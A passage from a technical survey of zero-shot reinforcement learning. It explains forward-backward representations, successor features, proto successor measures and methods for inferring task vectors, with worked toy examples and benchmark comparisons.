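If m is 30 near some state and the discount factor is 0.9, states like it are three times as common in the agent's discounted future as in the data. The action value is the average of m(s, a, s′)r(s′) over stored states.

When M was stored in a table, the agent learned it from an indicator of arrival in the target state s̃. With continuous states, a randomly chosen s̃ never matches the state the agent has reached, so the indicator would always be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. Because the indicator contributes to the update only at the state just reached, Blier and colleagues use that state directly instead of relying on a random s̃ to match it, which lets the agent learn from every transition.

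### Two maps and two conditions

The density m describes only one policy. It is also slow to use, because the agent has to average over many stored states to value each action. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, solve both problems by splitting m into two learned maps. The forward map F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, while the backward map B takes only the state to be reached. Both output d numbers. Together they form a forward-backward (FB) representation if they meet two conditions for every z:

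$$\begin{aligned}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds')&=F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(ds')\\ \pi_z(s)&=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z\end{aligned}$$

Under the first condition, F·B is the density of the successor measure for policy π_z. This means the agent is likely to reach s′ if the forward vector of its current state and action is similar to the backward vector of s′ (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The second condition defines each policy in terms of the predictions made for it.

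Given a reward r, the agent computes the task vector as an average over the data:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[r(s')\,B(s')\right]$$

The policy for this vector is optimal for r. To prove it, put the first condition into the formula for the action value. Since F does not depend on s′, it moves outside the average:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,r(s')\right]=F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$$

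This holds for every z, including z_r, so the action values of the policy for z_r are F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. By the second condition, that policy takes the action with the highest such value in every state. Policy improvement therefore can't change the policy, which means it is optimal.

The agent computes the average once per task. After that, each action requires one evaluation of F and a dot product. The same formula gives the value of other task vectors' policies under the new reward, so the agent could apply GPI across several values of z. Touati and Ollivier suggest doing this when z_r is unlike the vectors used in training, but they did not need it in their experiments.

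The fork with copper and tin is small enough for an exact solution. The agent can arrive in four states: the second fork M, or the end of an episode with copper only, tin only or both metals. Suppose each state makes up a quarter of the data. One solution has d = 4, where B is a list with a 2 in the position of the state reached and zeros elsewhere, and F is twice the list of discounted visits. A buyer who pays 1 only for copper alone has z = (0, 0.5, 0, 0), and one who pays 1 only for both metals has z = (0, 0, 0, 0.5).

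| State and action | F, buyer of copper alone | Value | F, buyer of both together | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| S, right | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| S, forward | (2, 1.8, 0, 0) | 0.9 | (2, 0, 0, 1.8) | 0.9 |
| M, left | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| M, right | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| M, centre | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1 |

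For the second buyer, the agent goes forward, takes the centre and earns 0.9. When its two base features were the amounts of copper and tin, it could not represent this buyer's reward and earned nothing. Only the row for going forward from S differs between the two buyers, because what follows that step depends on the policy.

This solution is really a table in disguise, with one number per reachable state. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in any finite environment if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. With continuous states, a finite d gives only an approximation. They show that if the estimated density is off by at most ε on average over the data, whatever the starting state and action, the policy for z_r falls short of the optimum by at most

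$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\max|r|$$

With a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards no larger than 1, this bound is 150 times the error. A more detailed version shows that, for a given reward, errors matter only for states and actions at most one step away from the best path.

### One training step

FB training needs stored transitions but no rewards. Touati and colleagues improved the original procedure in 2023. Each step of their version draws 1,024 transitions (s, a, s′) from the data and samples a task vector z for each. Half of these vectors point in random directions, and each of the others is B(g), the task vector for reaching a randomly chosen stored state g. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of training, on arbitrary sampled rewards, pseudo reward-free.

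The target comes from the Bellman equation for the successor measure. The time the agent will spend in a region is the probability of arriving there on the next step, plus γ times the measure from the next state onward. Let a′ be the action that π_z takes in s′, let bars mark slowly changing copies of F and B, and let s̃ be a random state from the data. Squaring the Bellman error and dropping a constant gives the loss

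$$\mathcal{L}(F,B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(\tilde s)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)\cdot\bar B(\tilde s)\right)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\right]$$

The first term makes the predictions consistent over time by pushing the density predicted from s at a random state s̃ towards γ times the density predicted from s′. The second term, which comes from the indicator, raises the predicted density at s′, the state the agent reached. The loss can be computed without knowing ρ, because averaging over ρ only requires sampling states from the data. The other transitions in the batch supply the random states, so a batch of 1,024 contains more than a million pairs of a transition and a random state.

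Without the second term, setting F and B to zero everywhere would reduce the loss to zero. Successor features can collapse in the same way when φ is trained on the Bellman error. In FB, zero would mean that the agent never reaches any state, which contradicts every transition in the data.

A crude model shows how the second term prevents the collapse. Suppose F·B has the same value c for every pair of states, and the slow copies start at zero. The loss is then c² − 2c, which is lowest at c = 1. Once the copies also reach 1, the loss with a discount factor of 0.9 is (c − 0.9)² − 2c, which is lowest at c = 1.9. The next values are 2.71 and 3.44, and they approach 10. This is the correct total of discounted visits, although the model is too simple to predict where they occur.

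The loss constrains only the product of F and B, so doubling F and halving B would leave the loss unchanged. Touati and colleagues therefore fix the scale of B with the orthogonality penalty from the Laplacian loss. They also add a smaller loss for the error in F·z alone, but it made only a modest difference.

The last part of the step trains the actor, a separate network that outputs an action for each state and task vector. A robot with continuous actions can't compare F·z across all possible actions, so training adjusts the actor to choose actions with a higher F·z. The system trains two forward networks and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. After a million such steps, F, B and the actor can be used with any task vector.

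### Successor features of a rescaled B

FB training also produces a set of base features. Let C be the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the data, and define φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s). By the first FB condition, the successor features of φ under π_z are

$$\int\phi(s')\,M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds')=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[C^{-1}B(s')B(s')^{\top}\right]F(s,a,z)=F(s,a,z)$$

So F is the successor features of a rescaled B. If the orthogonality penalty is zero, C is the identity and F is the successor features of B itself. The vector z_r contains the weights that best fit the reward as a weighted sum of φ. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that other universal successor feature methods need separate procedures to learn φ and ψ, while FB learns both together.

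The equation doesn't work in reverse, because successor features for an arbitrary φ predict φ correctly but need not reproduce the whole successor measure. FB has to approximate the measure, so training favors features that capture most of the long-run relationship between states.

This connection also limits the claim that FB covers every reward. With a finite d, FB keeps only the part of the reward in the linear span of B, so a reward uncorrelated with every entry of B gives z = 0. Researchers still dispute how much this excludes and whether training finds the intended solution, as the title of *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) suggests.

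Designers can use a smaller d if they restrict B's input. If tasks will depend only on a robot's position, B needs only the position, while F still takes in the full state. With a large enough d, the agent can then handle any reward that depends only on position. This includes a reward for standing in either of two places, which successor features with the two coordinates as φ could not represent.

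### The first tests

Touati and Ollivier tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game *Ms. Pacman*, using three random seeds for each. They compared it with deep Q-networks that took the goal as an extra input. In *Ms. Pacman*, the agent saw the screen and had to reach one of 148 positions without being caught by a monster. The deep Q-network failed at this until the researchers added hindsight experience replay, which treats states the agent reached as if they were its goals. FB learned faster than the improved network, without hindsight replay. Its success rate rose with d in both the game and the arm task, and the largest version matched the specialized deep Q-networks. But with d = 25 in the grid maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, because 25 dimensions were too few to distinguish neighboring cells clearly.

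The goal-trained networks could not accept the other tasks in the study. FB agents reached a goal while avoiding forbidden places that the researchers specified only after training. They also went to the nearer of two goals when given the sum of the two goals' task vectors. The action values for this task are not the sum of the values for the two goals, since an agent that goes to one doesn't also collect the other. FB can still represent them because F changes with z. For these harder tasks, the study presents sample paths and value maps rather than success rates.

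### The 2023 benchmark

Two years later, Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of FB with successor features, using 13 tasks in four simulated environments. In a four-room maze, the single task was to steer a point to any of 20 goals. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run and flip, a cheetah had to walk and run both forward and backward, and a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run and jump.

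The ten competing methods all used universal successor features but obtained φ in different ways. Besides the Laplacian and the diversity method APS, they included an autoencoder, a network trained to predict the next state, a contrastive method that gives similar features to states near each other on a path, and an untrained network. All the agents trained on stored data without rewards. The three datasets, RND, APS and Proto, were named after the exploration methods that collected them. The researchers ran every combination with ten random seeds, except that the APS agent could train only on the APS dataset.

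After training, each agent received 10,000 states labeled with their rewards or, in the maze, the goal itself. Its score was a percentage of what an ordinary agent achieved when trained on the same dataset with the task's reward. FB averaged 81 percent over all the datasets and 85 percent on RND. Laplacian features came second with 74 percent overall and 78 percent on their best dataset, Proto. The other methods did well on some tasks and failed on others.

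The raw scores on RND, averaged over the tasks in each environment and out of a possible 1,000, show this inconsistency:

| Method | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 710 | 654 | 513 | 606 |
| Laplacian features | 707 | 613 | 242 | 505 |
| Features from the successor measure of the data's own behavior | 532 | 621 | 255 | 663 |
| Features trained to predict the next state | 8 | 527 | 267 | 702 |
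| Untrained network | 9 | 258 | 230 | 685 |

Other methods sometimes outperformed FB. On the four-legged robot, even an untrained network scored higher. On the Proto data, Laplacian features scored 571 in the maze, while FB scored only 326. Features trained for predicting which action led from one state to the next beat FB on the cheetah with both APS and Proto data, but scored at most 8 in the maze. FB's advantage was that it never failed this badly in any environment where the data allowed good behavior.

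Comparing FB with the method in the third row of the table comes closest to isolating what FB adds. That method uses nearly the same loss, but it learns its features from the successor measure of whatever policy collected the data, while FB learns them from the successor measures of the policies π_z. FB scored twice as high on the cheetah and clearly higher in the maze, but lower on the four-legged robot, so learning features under the agent's own policies helped in only some environments.

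Another method factorized only the one-step transition probabilities. On RND it had the best maze score, 759, but averaged just 13 on the cheetah. Touati and colleagues suggest that a few dimensions are a poor fit for single steps, because a body hardly moves in one step and most patterns over its states stay almost unchanged. On a ring of 100 states, one random step multiplies a wave with one cycle per lap by 0.998 and a wave with ten cycles by 0.809, so dropping either wave from an approximation causes a similar error. Summing over the future with a discount factor of 0.99 turns these factors into 84 and 5, so an approximation with few dimensions can keep the long wave and drop the short one with relatively little error. This also explains the blurring in the grid maze, where the difference between neighboring cells is a short wave.

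### What the benchmark left out

All four environments were deterministic, and the agents received positions and velocities rather than images. Apart from the maze, the tasks rewarded the posture and movement of a single body. None required handling objects or following steps in a fixed order. Since the datasets came from exploration methods, the benchmark also provides little evidence about performance with data collected for one narrow purpose. Later work has moved to bodies that are harder to control. For example, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) adds recorded human motion to FB training for a humanoid.

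The percentages also depend on the reference agent. It did badly on the four-legged robot with Proto data, which raised the other methods' percentages, especially that of next-state prediction. Touati and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand on the walker with RND data, then used them almost everywhere else. The walker scores are therefore a less independent test than the others, though the same tuning applied to every method.

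Researchers still use these datasets. *SUAF* (2026) trains on five million RND transitions and follows the protocol of a variant called One-Step FB. The published code for that variant gives B three layers of 256 units, while the paper describes two layers of 512. The code and paper also differ on whether the networks normalize their layers. Such details make scores hard to compare across papers even when the data are the same. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) keeps the FB policies but proposes searching among them once the task is known, because the policy for z_r may not be the best one the network has learned.

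### Proto successor measures

In FB, F predicts where π_z leads, and π_z takes the actions with the highest values under F, so an overestimate in F can change the policy and then enter the next training target. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi et al., 2024) proposes a factorization that removes this choice of actions from training.

They start from the fact that every successor measure has to satisfy the same linear equations. The time an agent spends in a state must equal the time it starts there plus the discounted time it spends making transitions into that state. These equations depend on the environment but not on the policy. The solutions to a set of linear equations form a flat space, so a fixed offset b and fixed basis functions Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are enough to describe every policy:

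$$M^{\pi}=b+\sum_i c_i^{\pi}\,\Phi_i$$

Only the coordinates c depend on the policy. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with two states, which we can think of as two rooms. At each step the agent either stays or switches rooms, and it starts in the first room. Let c₁ and c₂ be the shares of its discounted future in which it chooses to stay in the first and second room. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shares in which it switches out of each room follow from these two numbers:

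$$\frac{1-c_1-0.9\,c_2}{1.9}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.9-0.9\,c_1-c_2}{1.9}$$

None of the four shares can be negative, so the possible pairs (c₁, c₂) fill a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0) for always switching, (1, 0) for always staying in the first room, and (0, 0.9) for switching once and then staying in the second room. Any reward is a linear function on this triangle, so some corner is always optimal. If the reward is for being in the first room, the optimal corner is (1, 0).

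In larger environments, networks learn b, the basis functions and the coordinates with a loss much like FB's. The training policies are random, but each is fixed by a seed number, which together with the state determines the action. Training evaluates these policies without maximizing over actions, which removes the feedback loop between overestimated values and policies. But a policy that picks an unrelated action in every state rarely moves far from where it starts. In a grid, it soon goes back and forth between cells. With a limited number of basis functions, training may therefore favor the differences between such policies over those that matter for purposeful behavior.

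The agent now searches for good behavior after the reward arrives. It must solve an optimization problem to find coordinates that maximize the return while keeping all visitation values nonnegative, whereas FB only computes an average. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats instant extraction, in which the computation doesn't grow with the number of learned policies, as the strictest form of zero-shot learning. It treats searching among learned policies as a borderline case outside that strict form.

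For robots with continuous actions, Agarwal and colleagues made the method more like its competitors. They split each basis function into a part for the present state and action and a part for the future state, and used the latter as base features. With 128 dimensions and five seeds on RND data, the method had the highest average in all four environments:

| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Moving point |
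|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian features | 137 | 317 | 601 | 501 |
| HILP | 348 | 194 | 290 | 308 |
| Forward-backward | 595 | 586 | 569 | 427 |
| Proto successor measure | 689 | 626 | 619 | 514 |

The new method leads FB on the walker only because of the flip task, where it scored 641 and FB scored 206. FB was slightly better on average on the other three walker tasks. In Touati and colleagues' earlier benchmark, FB scored 578 on the flip with data from the same exploration method, and Laplacian features averaged 613 on the walker, compared with 137 in the new table. The new table is therefore weak evidence that the new factorization is better than a well-tuned FB.

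A test on a simulated robot arm supports the argument about stability more directly. The proto successor measure quickly reached its best success rate and kept it, while FB's success rate fell back during training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to overestimation, but the test used only three seeds. They leave open how many basis functions an environment needs.

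## Telling the agent its task

A trained network of this kind has a policy for every task vector z, which is a list of 50 numbers. People describe a task with a reward, a goal, an example or a sentence, and task inference converts that description into z. This takes seconds and doesn't change the network, but a poor z selects the wrong policy even if the network has learned a good one.

### From rewards to a task vector

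With successor features, the usual method is linear regression. The agent takes a sample of states with known rewards and picks the z that brings φ(s)·z as close as possible to r(s) in mean squared error:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\mathbb{E}\left[(r(s)-\phi(s)\cdot z)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

The last factor measures how strongly each feature correlates with the reward, and the inverse corrects for features that are large or overlap. FB needs only the average of r(s)B(s), because F already contains the successor features of B multiplied by that inverse.

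The FB average is correct only if the sampled states are distributed like the training data ρ. For a sample from another distribution ρ′, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, give a correction:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[BB^{\top}\right]\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\left[BB^{\top}\right]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

Studies commonly use 10,000 to 50,000 labeled states per task. Researchers usually draw these states from the stored training data and compute the rewards with a short program. This takes very little effort in simulation but may not be possible outside it. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that the training data may be proprietary or unavailable, and that judging success from a single camera image is difficult and resource-intensive.

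### A better fit, a worse policy

Regression minimizes the error in the reward, but what matters is how the agent behaves. The fork with copper and tin shows the difference. Suppose the network returns the best policy for any weights on the two metals, and the sample contains each of the six transitions once. In the single-metal task, the reward is 1 for going left or right at either fork and 0 for going forward or taking the centre. In the centre task, the reward is 1 for taking the centre and 0 for everything else.

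| Transition | Features | Single-metal task: reward | Fitted reward | Centre task: reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, at S or M | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Right, at S or M | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Forward, at S | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre, at M | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.39 |

For the single-metal task, the regression gives w = (0.61, 0.61). The centre yields most of a unit of each metal, so its fitted reward is the highest, although its true reward is 0. Going forward from S appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, compared with 0.61 for going left. The agent goes forward, takes the centre and earns 0 when 1 was available.

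For the centre task, w is (0.24, 0.24) and the fitted reward for the centre is only 0.39 instead of 1. The centre still ranks highest, so the agent chooses it and earns 0.9, the most it can. Yet the regression fits this task worse, accounting for 39 percent of the squared reward, compared with 61 percent in the task where the agent earned nothing.

The network contains a policy that solves the single-metal task. With w = (1, 0), the agent goes left and earns 1. Regression instead gives w = (0.61, 0.61), because its total squared error is 1.56, compared with 2.64 for (1, 0).

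The result also depends on which states are in the sample, even when the reward and the network stay the same. If the left and centre transitions each appear ten times as often as the others, the regression gives w = (0.86, −0.42), and the agent goes left and earns 1.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* shows the same dependence using a point that moves around a ring-shaped region. Most of the stored positions were near the inner edge. When the rewards formed a square, two circles or a cross, the FB average produced smoothed versions of them that fitted best where data were plentiful. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) attributes such blurring to the linear relationship between rewards and task vectors, and proposes features that remove this linearity.

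### Goals, demonstrations and sentences

If the task is to reach a goal state g, no regression is needed, because B(g) is already the task vector. Using B(g) can work much better than describing the goal through rewards. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on a simulated humanoid with 50 target poses. The humanoid succeeded 50 percent of the time with B(g), but only 14 percent with a regression on rewards for being close to the pose. Averaging B over the 100 stored states closest to the pose gave 16 percent. Probably few of the stored states were close enough to the targets to represent them well.

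For a demonstration, Pirotta and colleagues place a reward on each state in proportion to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the training data. If ρₑ is the distribution of demonstrated states, the training distribution cancels:

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho_e(s)}{\rho(s)}\,B(s)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_e}\left[B(s)\right]$$

The task vector is the average of B over the states in the demonstration. The agent needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor the training data.

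In the exact FB solution for the fork, such an agent copies the demonstrator's route as well as the outcome. Suppose a demonstrator goes forward and then left, ending with copper only. Averaging B over the two states gives z = (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the task vector for a reward of 2 for reaching M and 2 for ending with copper only. Under this reward, going forward is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and going left at once is worth 2, so the agent repeats the detour. If the demonstrator wanted only copper, going left at once would have been better.

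The average also ignores the order of the states. This did little harm in Pirotta and colleagues' tests, because each state included the body's speed, which indicated what came next. When the states lack this information, they suggest training B on pairs of successive states. To track a recorded motion, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* recomputes the vector at every step from the next few states of the recording.

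If the demonstrator's actions are known, the agent can instead search for the z whose policy makes those actions most likely. In other variants, it searches for the z whose successor features match the discounted sums of B along the demonstration, much as inverse reinforcement learning matches feature expectations. These searches take minutes, while averaging B takes less than five seconds.

From a single demonstration, Pirotta and colleagues' averaging method earned about 69 percent of the demonstrator's return. The best conventional method earned 70 percent but needed about seven hours of training for each new behavior. Treating the demonstrated states as goals did best, at 77 percent, though it works for fewer kinds of imitation.

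People often can't predict what behavior a reward function will produce, so *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) accepts a sentence instead. A video model first generates frames showing what the task might look like in the agent's environment. The system then matches these frames to real observations from the agent's own data and imitates the result as a demonstration. An earlier system, GenRL, generated video in the same way but trained a new policy for every sentence. *RLZero*'s matching and imitation steps also work on existing videos of other bodies, including YouTube clips in a workshop version, *RL Zero* (2025). Users no longer need to write a reward, but the generated video now defines the task, and the imitation step can't correct a misleading video.

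### Keeping the ranking right

Tu and colleagues' own method, BLS, starts from a bound on the loss that covers both fork tasks. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and let M_r and M_r̂ be the discounted state visits of the best policies for r and r̂. The loss is (M_r − M_r̂)·r. The second policy is the best one for r̂, so (M_r̂ − M_r)·r̂ can't be negative. Adding it to the loss gives

$$\text{loss}\le(M_{\hat r}-M_r)\cdot(\hat r-r)\le\lVert M_{\hat r}-M_r\rVert_1\,\lVert\hat r-r\rVert_\infty$$

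The loss is therefore zero if the fit is exact, and also if the two policies visit the same states, however bad the fit is. In the centre task they visit the same states, so an error of 0.61 causes no loss. In the single-metal task the visits differ by 2.9 and the largest error is 0.98, so the bound on the loss is 2.8, while the actual loss is 1.

Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so BLS uses a substitute. It divides the sampled states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N and, starting from the regression's answer z_r, minimizes

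$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)\cdot z}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s)\cdot z-\phi(s)\cdot z_r)^2\right]$$

The two logarithms raise the lowest fitted rewards in G and lower the highest ones in N. The last term keeps the fitted rewards close to those from the regression. The search takes 500 gradient steps, or about a second, and does not change the network.

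Tu and colleagues tested BLS on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and object-handling tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent over nine environments.

| Features | Joint readings, regression | Joint readings, BLS | Images, regression | Images, BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
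| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

TD-JEPA was eight points behind FB with joint readings and regression, but level with it when BLS was used. Some of the differences between feature-learning methods in earlier benchmarks may therefore have come from the inference step rather than the features. A test with HILP in one maze supports this. Regression succeeded 74 percent of the time with 50 features, but only 9 percent with 500 features and the same number of reward samples. BLS stayed between 80 and 88 percent for every number of features tested.

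The gains are smaller when most states give some reward. On 20 control tasks, the average return rose from 563 to 619 out of 1,000. On 45 humanoid tasks, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.65 of an expert's return, but a regression that just gives high-reward samples more weight reached 0.61. Starting BLS from that regression's solution gave 0.70. Low values of λ work best when rewards are rare, and high values when they are frequent. The OGBench experiments used a different λ for each kind of feature.

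BLS would not help with the single-metal task. Its loss treats copper and tin alike, so their weights remain equal. The weights also stay positive here, so the centre always ranks first. A weighted sum can rank both single metals above a mixture that contains 0.8 of each only if both weights are negative, but the agent then puts off collecting anything until M and earns only 0.9. It can earn the full 1 only by giving up on one of the metals, and it can discover this only by comparing what different policies earn.

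### Searching among the policies

*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison by letting the agent act. Both methods start at z_r and change only the task vector, which has at most a few hundred entries, compared with millions of weights in the policy network.

ReLA corrects the value estimate. A policy's true action value is ψ·z_r plus the value of the part of the reward that the regression did not capture. A small network learns this second term from experience, and the agent then adjusts z to increase the sum. LoLA samples several vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, and moves toward the vectors that earned more reward. Each comparison requires returning the environment to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible elsewhere.

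After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved average returns by about 10 percent on standard control tasks and about 40 percent on a humanoid. Retraining the whole policy network from the same starting point initially made performance worse, and on the humanoid it destroyed the learned behavior within a few steps.

Sikchi and colleagues also looked for the source of the original error. They ran long searches for the best z, using either the true reward or the fitted one. If training had been perfect, the policy for z_r would already be the best one for the fitted reward. But searching on stored data with the fitted reward improved HILP and the proto successor measure by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so some of the loss came from imperfectly trained policies. Searching with the true reward did better still, so the regression also caused some of the loss.

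These gains did not carry over to OGBench. In Tu and colleagues' tests, averaged over five kinds of features, regression succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, LoLA 27.7 percent after 20 episodes, and ReLA 20.8 percent. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* ranks the methods in the same order on OGBench with FB. In OGBench, the agent gets a reward only at the goal, so a short search probably has too few successes to learn from.

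*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* itself searches without acting. For each candidate z, its method, ZOL, estimates how much more often the policy would visit each stored state than the data do:

$$\omega_z(s)\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]\cdot B(s)$$

Here s₀ is a starting state and a₀ is the policy's first action. ZOL then averages the stored rewards, weighted by these ratios, and adjusts z to raise the average, with penalties for extreme ratios and for moving far from z_r. Without ZOL's adjustments to the ratios and rewards, this average would be a multiple of F·z_r, which FB already uses to evaluate one task's policy under another task's reward. ZOL therefore depends on F and B being accurate, and may not recover a part of the reward that B misses.

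ZOL improved on FB in all 16 control tasks, raising the average return from 593 to 627. On OGBench, average success rose from 45 to 47 percent in the ZOL paper's own tests but fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.2 percent, in tests by Tu and colleagues. Their average includes large changes in both directions, as success rose from 8 to 34 percent on one object-handling task and fell from 70 to 52 percent in one maze.

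### Finding an unknown reward

All the methods described so far need rewards for some states before they start. If the reward is a person's reaction or tomorrow's electricity price, the agent has to act to find out what it is. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, treat this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. Here the options are task vectors. Rupf and colleagues had earlier arrived at nearly the same rule for choosing among them.

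The agent runs the regression on all the rewards it has seen, with a small constant λ to keep the inverse defined:

$$\hat z=V^{-1}\sum_i\phi(s_i)\,r_i,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}$$

It then follows the policy for the vector

$$z_t=\arg\max_z\ \psi(s_t,z)\cdot\hat z+\beta\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^{\top}V^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}$$

The first part is the policy's estimated value. The square root is a bonus that is large if the policy would collect combinations of features the agent has rarely seen. Successor features make the bonus possible because they predict what a policy will encounter before the agent tries that policy.

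In the fork world, this bonus can lead the agent to the right choice in the single-metal task. Let λ and β be 1, and suppose the agent has gone left once, right once and to the centre ten times. It still estimates equal prices for the two metals, so the centre route has a higher estimated value than going left, 0.10 compared with 0.07. But the bonus is 0.26 for the centre route and 0.53 for going left, so the agent goes left. After that trip, its estimated prices are 0.27 for copper and −0.09 for tin, and going left has the highest estimated value even without the bonus. The features still can't represent the reward, but the agent's choices have changed the sample it uses to estimate prices.

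Rupf and colleagues tested their version with FB on 12 control tasks. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched an agent that had used 50,000 labeled states. They also proved that the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes exact successor features, a reward that is a linear combination of the features, and a vector that changes only between episodes. In practice, changing the vector at every step was faster. Giving old rewards less weight let a simulated walker follow a target speed that changed during the episode.

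Bagot and colleagues used a 9-by-9 grid with noisy rewards, where the agent behaved optimally after 100 to 150 steps. Labeling all 81 cells would have taken fewer samples, so the method's advantage there is needing no labels in advance. The agent explores only differences its features capture. With one feature per block of cells, it had no reason to visit a block's far corners. Bagot and colleagues say they cannot proceed if the features do not encode the reward or the network has not learned a good policy for that reward.

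### Is it zero-shot?

Touati and colleagues call a method truly zero-shot if it receives an explicit reward function, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 elsewhere, and "few-shot, zero-planning" if it receives reward samples. By that standard, many published zero-shot scores are few-shot results, since the agents learned their tasks from thousands of states labeled with rewards.

The distinction matters little if a program supplies the labels, but a person who needed five seconds per state would take about 14 hours to label 10,000 states, and would have to do it again for every new task. The term "zero-shot" is fair in another respect, because the agent learns no new policy and the labels determine only the entries of z. BLS and ZOL stretch the term by adding a search, though the search needs no further experience. LoLA, ReLA and the bandit methods also leave the network's policies unchanged,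 but they go beyond the term because the agent has to act in the environment, sometimes badly, before it knows which policy to use.

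## Can one representation serve every reward?

Task inference can only select among policies that the network has already learned. In theory, a forward-backward representation that exactly satisfies its two conditions includes an optimal policy for every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, by Chongyi Zheng, Royina Jayanth and Benjamin Eysenbach, examines when such a representation exists and whether training finds it.

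### How many dimensions it takes

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between n state-action pairs under one policy. If the current pair counts as a visit, the policy's successor measure is the n-by-n matrix (I − γP)⁻¹. This matrix has an inverse, so its rank is n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The product of F and B has rank at most d, because each of its rows is a weighted sum of the d rows of B. The product can therefore equal the successor measure only if d is at least n. Touati and Ollivier proved that d = n is enough.

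The exact solution for the fork needed only four dimensions because its B recorded just the four states the agent could arrive in. Recording the action as well would take six dimensions. With continuous states, n is infinite, and a bigger network doesn't help because the length of the vectors sets the limit.

If d is smaller than n, some rewards give a task vector of zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action, whatever the true values are. Multiplying such a reward by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000, which is why Zheng and colleagues say the error can be arbitrarily large. This scaling does no practical harm because it changes neither the best policy nor the share of the return that the agent loses.

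More seriously, this problem affects many rewards. With 1,000 state-action pairs and 50 dimensions, the rewards whose task vector is zero form a 950-dimensional space. If a reward assigns an independent random number to each pair, B captures only about 5 percent of its variation on average. Taken literally, the claim to cover every reward is therefore false in any large environment.

### The case for a short vector

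People rarely ask for random rewards, though. Touati and colleagues accept that a finite d guarantees optimal behavior only for rewards in the span of B, but argue that a few dimensions can still describe long-run behavior well. Over many steps, the agent's position depends less and less on where it started, so fine patterns over the states fade sooner than broad ones. On the earlier ring, where the agent moves at random, if the discount factor is close to 1, a wave with ten cycles per lap gets about a hundredth of the weight of a wave with one.

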